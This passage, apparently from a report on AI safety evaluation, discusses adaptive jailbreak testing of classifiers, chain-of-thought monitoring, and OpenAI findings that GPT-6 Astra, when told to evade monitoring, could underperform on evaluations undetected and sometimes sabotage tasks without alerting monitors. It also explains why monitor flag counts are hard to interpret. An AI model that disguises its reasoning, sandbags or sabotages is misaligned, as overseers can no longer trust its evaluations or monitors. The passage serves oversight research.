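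Other developers reported similar limits in 2026. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Cunningham and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that expert testers outside the paid programme, with considerable effort, found methods that worked on all the questions for the version with two classifiers. About 1,700 hours of testing the final version produced no method that obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. Hours of effort are a more useful measure than an average catch rate, but they depend on the testers' skill. OpenAI observed that its more skilled groups succeeded in less time.

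The model that produces the outputs may also avoid detection. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI warned that if models learn to disguise this reasoning when they know it is monitored, tests could overestimate how safe they are. GPT-5.4 Thinking showed little ability to do this. When OpenAI told it to control its reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

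Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. These results came mainly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it evades monitoring in ordinary use. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

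In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of cases, raising 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%. Telling these explanations apart requires estimating the monitor's catch rate for each model, for example on tasks where testers have told the model to misbehave. That estimate may be wrong if unprompted misbehaviour looks different from misbehaviour that testers request.
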